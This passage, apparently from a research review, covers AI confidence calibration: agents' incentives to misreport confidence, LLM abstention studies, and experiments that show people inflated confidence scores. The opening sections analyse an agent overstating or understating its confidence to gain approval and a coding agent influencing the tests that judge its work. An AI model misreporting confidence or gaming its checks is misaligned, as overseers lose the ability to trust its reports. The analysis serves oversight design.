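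Another assumption is that the agent is scored on every task, including those it hands over. If it receives a Brier penalty only when it acts, the incentive can reverse, giving it a reason to understate its confidence. An agent with an 85% chance of success would expect a penalty of 0.13 and a gain of 0.05 from acting, so it would do better to report less than 80% and avoid being scored. It would report enough confidence to act only when its chance of success was above about 95%. Testing some of the rejected actions, with the weighting that Chen and colleagues describe, would remove this reason to understate confidence, but the agent would still gain from being allowed to act without approval.

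The theory covers single decisions, but a supervisor who works with the same agent for months can lower its autonomy after too many failures. This could discourage the agent from exaggerating its confidence, though the supervisor may need hundreds of outcomes to detect exaggeration.

A small enough gain from approval might seem harmless. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a condition under which honest advice survives an adviser's outside interest D:

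γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is the least the adviser would lose by being dishonest under an independent evaluation. The adviser's own report can shift the evaluation by up to ε, and L measures how strongly the payment depends on the evaluation. With a continuous confidence scale, however, this loss can be arbitrarily small, as when an agent reports 80% instead of 79%. A small gain therefore narrows the range of exaggerated cases but does not eliminate it. Cutting the gain from 0.05 to 0.0005 reduces the range from 22 points to about 2.

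The term 2Lε matters for a coding agent that writes the tests used to judge its own work. Larger rewards for accuracy can outweigh the agent's interest in approval, but they also increase what it can gain by influencing the tests. Della Penna therefore recommends evaluating each adviser with evidence that the adviser's own report cannot influence.

### Commitment and separate roles

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which reduce the agent's autonomy. In the first, called commitment, the supervisor decides in advance which kinds of action the agent may take and sends everything else, including cases below the threshold, to a competent human or a more capable model. A control system blocks any departure from this policy.

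If the human reviewer is as good as the theory assumes, no useful work is lost. If reviewers are tired and approve everything, the benefit shrinks. The policy is also hard to enforce because it requires truthful reports and the supervisor cannot see the true probabilities. Lovén and colleagues assume that enforcement works, and their theorem does not cover how to achieve it. A supervisor could avoid the problem by ignoring confidence and approving only certain kinds of task, such as spelling corrections, but this would waste whatever the agent knows about individual cases.

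A penalty for moving too far from an earlier, well-calibrated version of the model can act as a weaker form of commitment, because it limits how far training can distort the reports. The limit disappears if the developer keeps replacing the earlier version with the latest one, since the exaggeration can then build up.

The second remedy is to separate acting from estimating. One model chooses the action, and another, the critic, estimates its probability of success. The critic's reward depends only on accuracy, so getting an action approved does not increase it. This requires a second model with as much knowledge of the action as the first. Tasks the critic rejects also remain undone unless someone else takes them over.

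Small errors by the critic affect approvals more than they affect calibration. Suppose the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and true probabilities are again spread evenly. With an 80% threshold, the critic wrongly approves about 2% of all cases, compared with the 22% that the exaggerating agent gets wrongly approved. Halving the errors cuts the critic's extra Brier penalty to a quarter but only halves the number of wrong approvals.

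Separating the critic from the acting model still leaves the acting model with an incentive to get approval. Lovén and colleagues assume that the acting model always chooses the most valuable action. But if its training rewards approval, it could learn to produce work that the critic overrates, much as best-of-N selection finds answers that a verifier overrates. The developer would then have to keep testing the critic on the acting model's latest work.

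## Whether language models act on the confidence they state

The critic in the last section supplies a probability, and a control system enforces the threshold. Many systems instead leave the decision to the model that gives the answer. A chatbot decides whether to say "I don't know", search for more information or change its answer when a user objects. A developer can recalibrate the chatbot's stated confidence, but this doesn't change its behaviour unless the developer gives the model the corrected number. Even when nothing rewards a model for exaggerating, its decisions may not follow the confidence it states.

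### Penalties for wrong answers

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a test called RiskEval on ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from school mathematics, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Each prompt included the scoring, which was 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models also had to state their confidence. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above 91% confidence, and with a penalty of 100 only above 99%.

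The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is desirable because the penalty has no effect on whether an answer is correct. But the models also kept answering almost every question, whatever the penalty. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers also checked how often each decision matched the one that the model's stated confidence implied. These are the results for five of the models on GPQA Diamond, averaged over penalties of 10 or more:

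| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Decisions matching stated confidence | Score | Score with an outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 67.5% | 0.089 | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 82.6% | 0.070 | 16.0% | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.9% | 0.089 | 16.0% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 0.066 | 42.0% | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5% | 0.159 | 64.5% | −0.149 | −0.058 |

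The scores are average points divided by one plus the penalty. The last column shows what the score would have been if a program had applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence.

GPT-5 nano was fairly well calibrated, but its decisions almost never matched its stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less well calibrated, yet its decisions matched its stated confidence much more often, because answering every question is consistent with being nearly certain of every answer. If a model always stated 100% confidence and never abstained, its decisions would match its confidence perfectly.

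The outside threshold raised all five scores, mainly by making the models abstain. Even the best system then scored only 0.007 more than the zero it would have scored by abstaining on every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, where ECE was at least 0.47, all ten models would have scored below zero even with the outside threshold, because their inflated confidence put wrong answers above it.

Earlier work suggests that models can work out when refusing is best but fail to combine that calculation with answering a question. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. Given a pure gamble on the same terms instead, the models refused 93% to 99% of the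 time.

Using separate calls for the answer, the confidence and the decision improved scores when the penalty for errors was high. With a penalty of 8, the average GPQA score rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt gave −3.43. All three scores were below the zero that refusing every question would earn.

### Bets, searches and objections

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found similar gaps in other kinds of decisions. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first experiment, a model estimated the probability of an event listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then bet up to $100 at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen.

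Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models bet sensibly on a fair coin, so they could do the task in a simple case. Moving their estimates part of the way towards the market's odds after seeing them would not explain the bets on the other side, because that would change the size of the best bet but not its side.

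In the second experiment, the models could use a search tool if they were unsure of an answer. In the third, a user told them that their answer was wrong. A consistent model would search or back down more often when its confidence was low. The researchers measured this consistency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that behaviour follows the order of the confidence scores perfectly. In the third experiment, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The much smaller Gemma 2 9B reached 0.76.

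Across all the experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency averaged 0.17, but seven models are too few to estimate it precisely. The measure used for searches and objections depends only on the order of the scores, and recalibration can leave that order unchanged.

Pal and colleagues also compared ways of measuring confidence. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.127 and an average consistency of 0.36. Agreement among repeated answers had a similar ECE of 0.117 but a consistency of 0.61. However, they used stated confidence only for bets and searches, and agreement only for objections, so the difference in consistency may come from the tasks.

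### Internal confidence and abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a closer link between confidence and behavior when they measured more than the confidence models state. They asked models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Their main measure of confidence was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, adjusted by temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than the difficulty of the question did.

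To test for causation, the researchers altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. They computed the average difference between activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28% of the new questions. This rose to 66.5% when the researchers pushed the model towards low confidence and fell to 7% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

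A weakness of this evidence is that some of the effect may follow from how the researchers defined high confidence. They defined it by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of the abstention option, so the difference they added may partly represent abstaining itself.

In the last experiment, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. The researchers estimated the threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For GPT-4o, leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it was

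threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a threshold equal to its confidence. GPT-4o was much more cautious. At 80% confidence, it was already abstaining half the time when the threshold was 46%, and at 60% confidence when the threshold was only 10%.

The multiplier, which the researchers call the scale, was 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma gave its confidence too little weight, since a 10-point rise in confidence offset only a 6.6-point rise in the threshold.

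Gemma's result also depended on the prompt's wording. With the original prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded a Llama model that abstained on only 4% of questions when given the option. Their results show how confidence affects abstention in models that do abstain, but not whether a model will abstain often enough.

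### What stated confidence predicts

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. Stated confidence correlated with option probability at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even when the other was known, so the two are partly different signals.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. It learned only afterwards that it could either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For option probabilities in models that answer without reasoning first, the difference was only 0.015, which could be due to chance.

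Stated confidence can be an estimate of correctness even if it predicts correctness less well than it predicts the model's decision to answer. Suppose a model roughly estimates its chance of being right, states that estimate, and withholds the answer whenever the estimate is low. The stated number would then predict the model's decision perfectly but correctness only roughly.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer. But the simpler explanation could produce the same pattern, because errors in the rough estimate would also remain after the subtraction and would predict the choice without predicting correctness. On either explanation, something unrelated to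 correctness influences both the stated confidence and the decision.

In Gemma 4 31B, activations recorded just after the answer predicted the later choice (AUROC 0.94) better than they predicted correctness (0.66). Kumaran also shifted the model's activations along a direction linked to stated confidence, after removing the part of that direction shared with option probability. Shifting them towards low confidence increased abstention. Shifting them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with. The direction came from activations recorded before the model had an option to abstain, so this experiment avoids the weakness of the earlier one.

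### The right order but the wrong threshold

These results are compatible with RiskEval because a model can abstain on its least confident answers and still abstain far too rarely. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with stated confidences of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 10%. Confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But if a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold should be 90%. The model abstains on 9 questions instead of 89, and only 20 of its 100 decisions match its stated confidence.

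The model therefore needs a way to adjust its threshold to the stakes. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to provide one in the prompt. They offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. They also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this reduced the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%.

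The researchers compared this with an outside rule that accepted the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence:

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong answers with I-CALM | Wrong answers with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

Llama's own decisions separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. This is possible if the decisions draw on information that the stated number lacks. GPT-5 mini did better with the outside rule.

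GPT-5 mini responded to the payoffs, but not by calculating expected value. In a separate test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should have raised the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to above 99%. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5%. With that reward, abstaining is always the better choice, yet the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. The model's weak response to the penalty helps explain why RiskEval, which varied only the penalty, found so little change.

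Asking for a confidence score also affected the decision whether to answer. Without that request, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and it was worse at choosing which ones to answer.

### Testing decisions as well as words

An instruction can make a model abstain more without making it follow a stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt included the probability that their answer was correct.

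Larger models can respond more to the threshold. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' tests abstained more as the threshold rose, although their scores were negative at high thresholds.

A low ECE is therefore little evidence that a model that makes its own decisions will abstain when it should. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers.

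If a program makes the decision, the calibration of the score it uses directly affects the result. Moon tested this with P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. After recalibration on labels from the test questions, the models answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, with 71% accuracy. With the "I abstain" line, they had answered only 7%. But when Moon recalibrated the scores on TriviaQA questions and applied a 75% threshold to PopQA questions, the system scored worse than if it had always abstained.

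A model trained to follow confidence thresholds can also apply them inconsistently. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

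## People advised by a model that overstates its confidence

In many systems, a person makes the final decision after seeing the model's answer and confidence score. People may give the score too little or too much weight, and a developer who knows which mistake they make could adjust the displayed score to compensate. A score that is wrong as a probability might then lead to better judgements than an accurate one.

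### Moving halfway

Suppose a person gives each of two answers a 50% chance, and always moves halfway from their own estimate to the one a model shows them. A calibrated model gives one of the answers 80%. If the person knows nothing that the model doesn't, they should also end at 80%, but they end at 65%, which is 15 points too low. If the model's 80% is shown to them as 100%, they end at 75%, only 5 points too low.

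A user who adopts the model's number outright ends at 80% in the first case and 100% in the second, which is 20 points too high. The exaggeration cuts the extra Brier penalty from 0.0225 to 0.0025 for a user who moves halfway to the model's number, but raises it from zero to 0.04 for a user who adopts the number outright. If half the users are of each kind, the average penalty rises from 0.011 to 0.021. Showing everyone 86% would minimize the average penalty, but would only lower it to 0.009.

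Exaggeration can also change which answer a person gives. Someone who starts out thinking the model's answer has a 10% chance of being right raises that to 45% after seeing a model confidence of 80%, and keeps their own answer. After seeing 100%, they raise it to 55% and switch to the model's answer.

### Raising the confidence that people see

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea on four tasks: placing paintings in art periods, matching photographs to US cities, detecting sarcasm in Reddit comments and guessing people's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two options. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. They knew that the advice was about 80% accurate but never learned which answers were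 right. The "AI" advice was the average response of an earlier group of people, with an ECE of 0.074.

The researchers fitted a two-stage model of behaviour to nearly 7,900 responses from 246 people. The first stage, activation, predicts whether a person will change their response, which people did about half the time. The second, integration, predicts how much they will change it if they do. Each stage is a small neural network with twelve inputs, including the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and the person's age and education.

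The two stages matter because an average shift halfway toward the advice can come from people who ignore half of the advice and adopt the rest. Exaggerated confidence helps these people only if it leads them to ignore less of the advice. When they adopt the advice, the exaggeration makes them too confident.

The researchers then looked for a better number to display. They converted each confidence p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and changed it by the formula

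new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β.

Here α stretches the differences between scores and β sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 80% becomes 92% and no answer gets less than 73%. The recommended answer and the order of the scores stay the same. To choose α and β, the researchers predicted people's final responses with the behaviour model and minimized the logarithmic penalty on those predicted responses. The fitted β was large, so even doubtful answers were shown with fairly high confidence.

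They tested the result on 50 new US participants per task, who saw either the original or the transformed scores. The transformed scores produced larger gains in accuracy on nearly every task. In a second test with British participants, final accuracy with the transformed scores was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009). The British participants also changed their responses more often with the transformed scores, by 14 points, so the exaggeration led them to ignore less advice.

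In a further experiment on the paintings, some participants saw the same high confidence with every answer, so the scores gave no information about which answers were doubtful. After adjustment for differences in first responses, their accuracy rose by 29.1 points, compared with 28.5 for people who saw the transformed scores and 19.0 for those who saw the original ones. The groups had only 24 to 28 people each, but the result suggests that accuracy rose because people followed the advice more, not because they judged better when to follow it. On this task the advice was about 90% accurate and people alone were about 64% accurate, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. People who saw the transformed scores got 83% right, less than if they had copied every answer.

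The exaggeration may also have partly corrected the original scores, which may have been too low on the paintings. Averages of many people's judgements are often underconfident, and the researchers reported calibration only for the four tasks together.

### When wrong advice becomes more persuasive

An experiment with a weaker adviser had the opposite result. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to match photographs to three US cities. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI but only 7.2 points with the overconfident one. When the advice was wrong, people adopted it 28% of the time with the calibrated AI and 41% of the time with the overconfident one. The underconfident AI raised accuracy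 by only 6.5 points because people rejected more of its correct answers.

One difference from the earlier study is how much better the AI was than the people. If a person and an AI make mistakes independently on questions with two options, an AI that is 90% accurate is right in 84% of its disagreements with a person who is 64% accurate. When the AI is 70% accurate and the person 65%, the AI is right in only 56% of them, so the person gains little by following it more often.

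This explains a small benefit but not a loss. The loss probably arose because people had been choosing fairly well which advice to take, and inflated scores would have interfered with that choice. People got about 65% of these photographs right without help, while the calibrated group got about 77%, more than the AI's own 70%.

### Too little trust and too much

Exaggeration makes sense only if people react too weakly to advice, and many do. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of estimates from 377 people. Before and after seeing an AI recommendation, participants judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21. On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They hardly moved when it confirmed a strong belief and moved most when it contradicted one. Kovach and colleagues also cite a study of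 radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight, a pattern called automation neglect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that US military cadets and the general public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, although such counts also depend on how often the advice is correct.

However, reacting weakly to advice can be sensible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. More persuasive advice might have made these experts less accurate.

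Some people trust AI too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct mistakes when they had a favourable attitude to AI or when a correction took extra effort.

No single degree of overstatement suits all these users. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) studied 150 loan specialists and found that AI advice improved men's decisions nearly four times as much as women's, although both did about equally well without it. A developer could adjust the confidence shown to each user, but would first need records of that user's decisions on cases with known outcomes.

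### What people learn from repeated use

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied how people adapt to exaggerated confidence scores, which Vodrahalli and colleagues did not. They asked 200 people to judge whether an AI's answers were right. Participants saw moving dots in two colours, then the AI's claim about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that claim. Both colours had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. They got feedback after each of 50 trials.

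With an overconfident AI, people correctly judged 55% of its answers in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. The share of the AI's wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. People did about as well with an underconfident AI. When high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, people correctly judged only 69% of its answers, and 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern.

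Such learning would undo a developer's exaggeration. Li and Steyvers model it with the same kind of log-odds formula that Vodrahalli and colleagues used to change the scores, so in principle a user can learn to reverse the change and read 92% as 80% again. The user who moves halfway toward the model's estimate would then be back at 65%. The developer could exaggerate further, but only up to 100%.

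The experiment made learning easy. The AI's answers were mostly right above a certain confidence and mostly wrong below it, so people needed to learn only one cutoff, about 75% for the overconfident AI. A perfect observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Participants also got immediate feedback, which people who use AI advice at work often lack.

Feedback turned out to be essential in a study by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In one of their experiments, students discussed reasoning questions with a language model that had argued for either the right answer or the wrong one in all four earlier conversations. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student was confident of and had got right. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind:

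| | Earlier advice always right | Earlier advice always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, constant errors did not make the model less persuasive (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Jones and colleagues varied the accuracy of the advice rather than a confidence score, but people who cannot tell that an adviser is always wrong are unlikely to notice when confidence scores are 10 points too high. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, which gave no feedback, only 26% of the people advised by the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident.

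Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people, who learned at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated and got feedback on ten practice questions. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on 30 later questions without feedback:

| | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning or feedback | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
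| Warning and feedback | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Most people now recognized the overconfidence, and they adopted wrong advice less often. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones. The warning may have encouraged this, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. People also had only ten practice questions, far fewer than the 50 trials that Li and Steyvers used.

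Repeated use can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, while their accuracy stayed the same. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested whether such a shift could be useful. 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then worked without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious, another saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

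Only the first group became better calibrated. Their ECE fell by 4.6 percentage points because they became less certain in general and gave fewer extreme probabilities, not because they learned which cells were difficult. Calibrated scores from such an accurate AI are close to certainty most of the time, so they didn't help novices who were already too certain.

The most useful distortion therefore depends on the purpose. Overstated confidence may help people who ignore good advice make a better decision now, while understated confidence may teach overconfident people to judge better on their own. The experiment did not include an AI that overstated its confidence. It also tested people in the same session, so it's unclear how long the benefit lasts.

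### Showing people a false number

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their transformed scores can mislead users, and they do not recommend the method for practical use. The scores most mislead people who read them as probabilities. Suppose a doctor skips a biopsy when an AI shows at least 90% confidence that a growth is harmless. If the display turns 80% into 92%, the doctor skips biopsies for patients whose growths have a 20% chance of being harmful.

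Telling users about the exaggeration would make it honest but could remove the benefit, because they might correct for it or distrust the advice altogether, as people did in the second experiment by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also worry that developers who are allowed to adjust scores for users' benefit could adjust them for their own. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proposes that developers keep the calibrated probability available and label any altered score, including one meant for teaching.

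### Helping people without changing the probability

Dreyfuss and Hoong found a way to make advice more persuasive without stating anything false. They showed some loan specialists an AI's estimate of the chance that an applicant would repay, and told others only whether the estimate was above or below 50%. The second group's decisions were about 7% faster and 4 percentage points more accurate than the first group's, and 6 points more accurate than those of specialists without AI advice.

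Less information can help because it groups borderline cases with clear ones. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, and the AI's estimate is 60%. If the specialist moves halfway toward the AI's estimate, they end at 45% and refuse the loan. If they learn only that the estimate is above 50%, and know that such applicants repay 80% of the time on average, they move halfway toward 80%, end at 55% and approve the loan. Telling them only that the estimate is above 50% is truthful, but it has the same effect as exaggerating the estimate to 80%.

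The method has a drawback in other cases. If the specialist starts at 10% and the AI's estimate is 95%, they move to 52.5% when they see the full number but only to 45% when they see the grouped version. The choice of cutoffs also matters, since 30% and 70% worked less well in the experiment. In that experiment, the specialists' own judgement added nothing to the AI's estimate, so hiding the details did less harm than it might elsewhere.

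Language models usually convey confidence through their wording, which can mislead people even when the models' internal probabilities are good. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates had an AUROC of only about 0.6, and on multiple-choice questions they were much too high. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

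The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and selected those in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. With these explanations, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so doubting the model's answer didn't help them find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

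Showing calibrated numbers has helped some users. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), 181 people answered exam questions with a model's help, and its confidence scores mainly benefited those who had been doing worst. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's confidence improved their decisions about when to rely on it, but asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. A chart of past performance seemed to make them follow the AI more, even when it was wrong.

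Developers could also change when people see the advice. Vodrahalli et al. and Li et al. both had participants answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Showing the advice first might reduce this, but it could also discourage people from thinking about the question themselves. Neither study compared the two orders.

Training users is another option, but Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude from earlier research that it rarely works unless it is extensive, and that any benefits tend not to carry over to other subjects. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment did learn to interpret an AI's scores in about nine minutes, though the task was simple and they got immediate feedback. A hospital could offer similar practice using old cases with known outcomes, and repeat it whenever a new version of the model changes what the scores mean.

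## People who know something the model does not

Someone who weighs a model's confidence sensibly can still go wrong if they have information the model lacks, such as what a patient told them. A calibrated score is right on average over all the cases that receive it, but it may be far off for the cases in which this person has reason to feel confident.

### Two scores and two states of mind

Suppose a model suggests diagnoses, each with a confidence of either 60% or 70%. A doctor examines each patient and either feels sure that the suggested diagnosis is right or has doubts. At each score, the doctor feels sure in half the cases. The model is right this often:

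| | Doctor feels sure | Doctor has doubts | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says 60% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Model says 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Even when a model's 60% and 70% scores are both calibrated, a doctor who feels sure should sometimes trust a diagnosis scored at 60% more than one scored at 70%. This might happen if the doctor's sureness comes from talking to the patient in the 60% cases, but from a misleading symptom that also raised the model's score in the 70% cases.

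The doctor's own feeling is informative too. If the two scores are equally common, the diagnosis is right 75% of the time when the doctor feels sure and 55% of the time when they have doubts. It therefore seems reasonable to trust a diagnosis more when either kind of confidence is higher. Suppose accepting a wrong diagnosis costs 1 and ordering a further test costs 0.25, so that accepting is worthwhile above 75%. These are the average losses under three rules:

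| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Test every patient | 0.25 |
| Accept unless the score is 60% and the doctor has doubts | 0.2375 |
| Accept at 60% only when sure, and at 70% only when in doubt | 0.20 |

The second rule is the best one for a doctor whose trust in a diagnosis never falls as the confidence rises. The third is better, but a doctor would be unlikely to think of it without seeing the four percentages. The advertising filter caused a similar problem by using information that the relevance score lacked.

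### Human-aligned calibration

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) call a decision maker rational if higher confidence, whether the model's or their own, never makes them less willing to act. They proved that there are infinitely many situations in which the model's score is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, yet every policy that is rational in this sense does worse than the best possible policy. This can happen even if the score is the exact probability given everything the model can observe, so a better model of the same data would not help.

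"Rational" has a narrow meaning here. Under ordinary decision theory, a doctor who knew the four percentages would use the third rule. The theorem applies to people who see two confidences but don't know how they interact, which is the usual situation.

The researchers propose a property called human-alignment. If neither the model's score b nor the person's own confidence h goes down, the outcome must be at least as likely as before:

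P(correct | b, h) ≤ P(correct | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′.

The example breaks this condition because, when the doctor feels sure, raising the score from 60% to 70% lowers the chance of being right from 90% to 60%. When the condition holds, at least one rational policy is also the best policy. When it fails by at most α, some rational policy falls short of the best by at most α times a constant that depends on the stakes. With the stakes above, the constant is 1.375 and the largest violation is 0.30, so the limit is about 0.41. The actual loss, 0.0375, is far below that limit.

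A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the score separately at each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The system would ask the doctor how sure they are and then display 90%, 30%, 60% or 80%. A doctor who accepts everything above 75% would then be following the best rule.

The displayed number already includes the doctor's opinion, so the doctor must not count that opinion again. If the groups capture everything the doctor knows, the doctor's only contribution is to say how sure they are.

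### Evidence on alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked their theory on 15,063 judgements by 471 people, from the four tasks Vodrahalli and colleagues used. Alignment nearly held for matching photographs to cities, which was also the only task on which people with AI advice separated the two possible outcomes better than the AI did alone.

The size of the misalignment fits the results less well. The average alignment error was 20 times as large for guessing incomes as for dating paintings, yet people with advice fell only 0.1 percentage points short of the AI's AUROC on incomes (79.9% against 80.0%), compared with 4.7 on paintings (82.0% against 86.7%). The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge they did not show that better alignment improves decisions on any one task.

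*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people that tested this directly. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards tended to point the wrong way when the AI's confidence was too high or too low.

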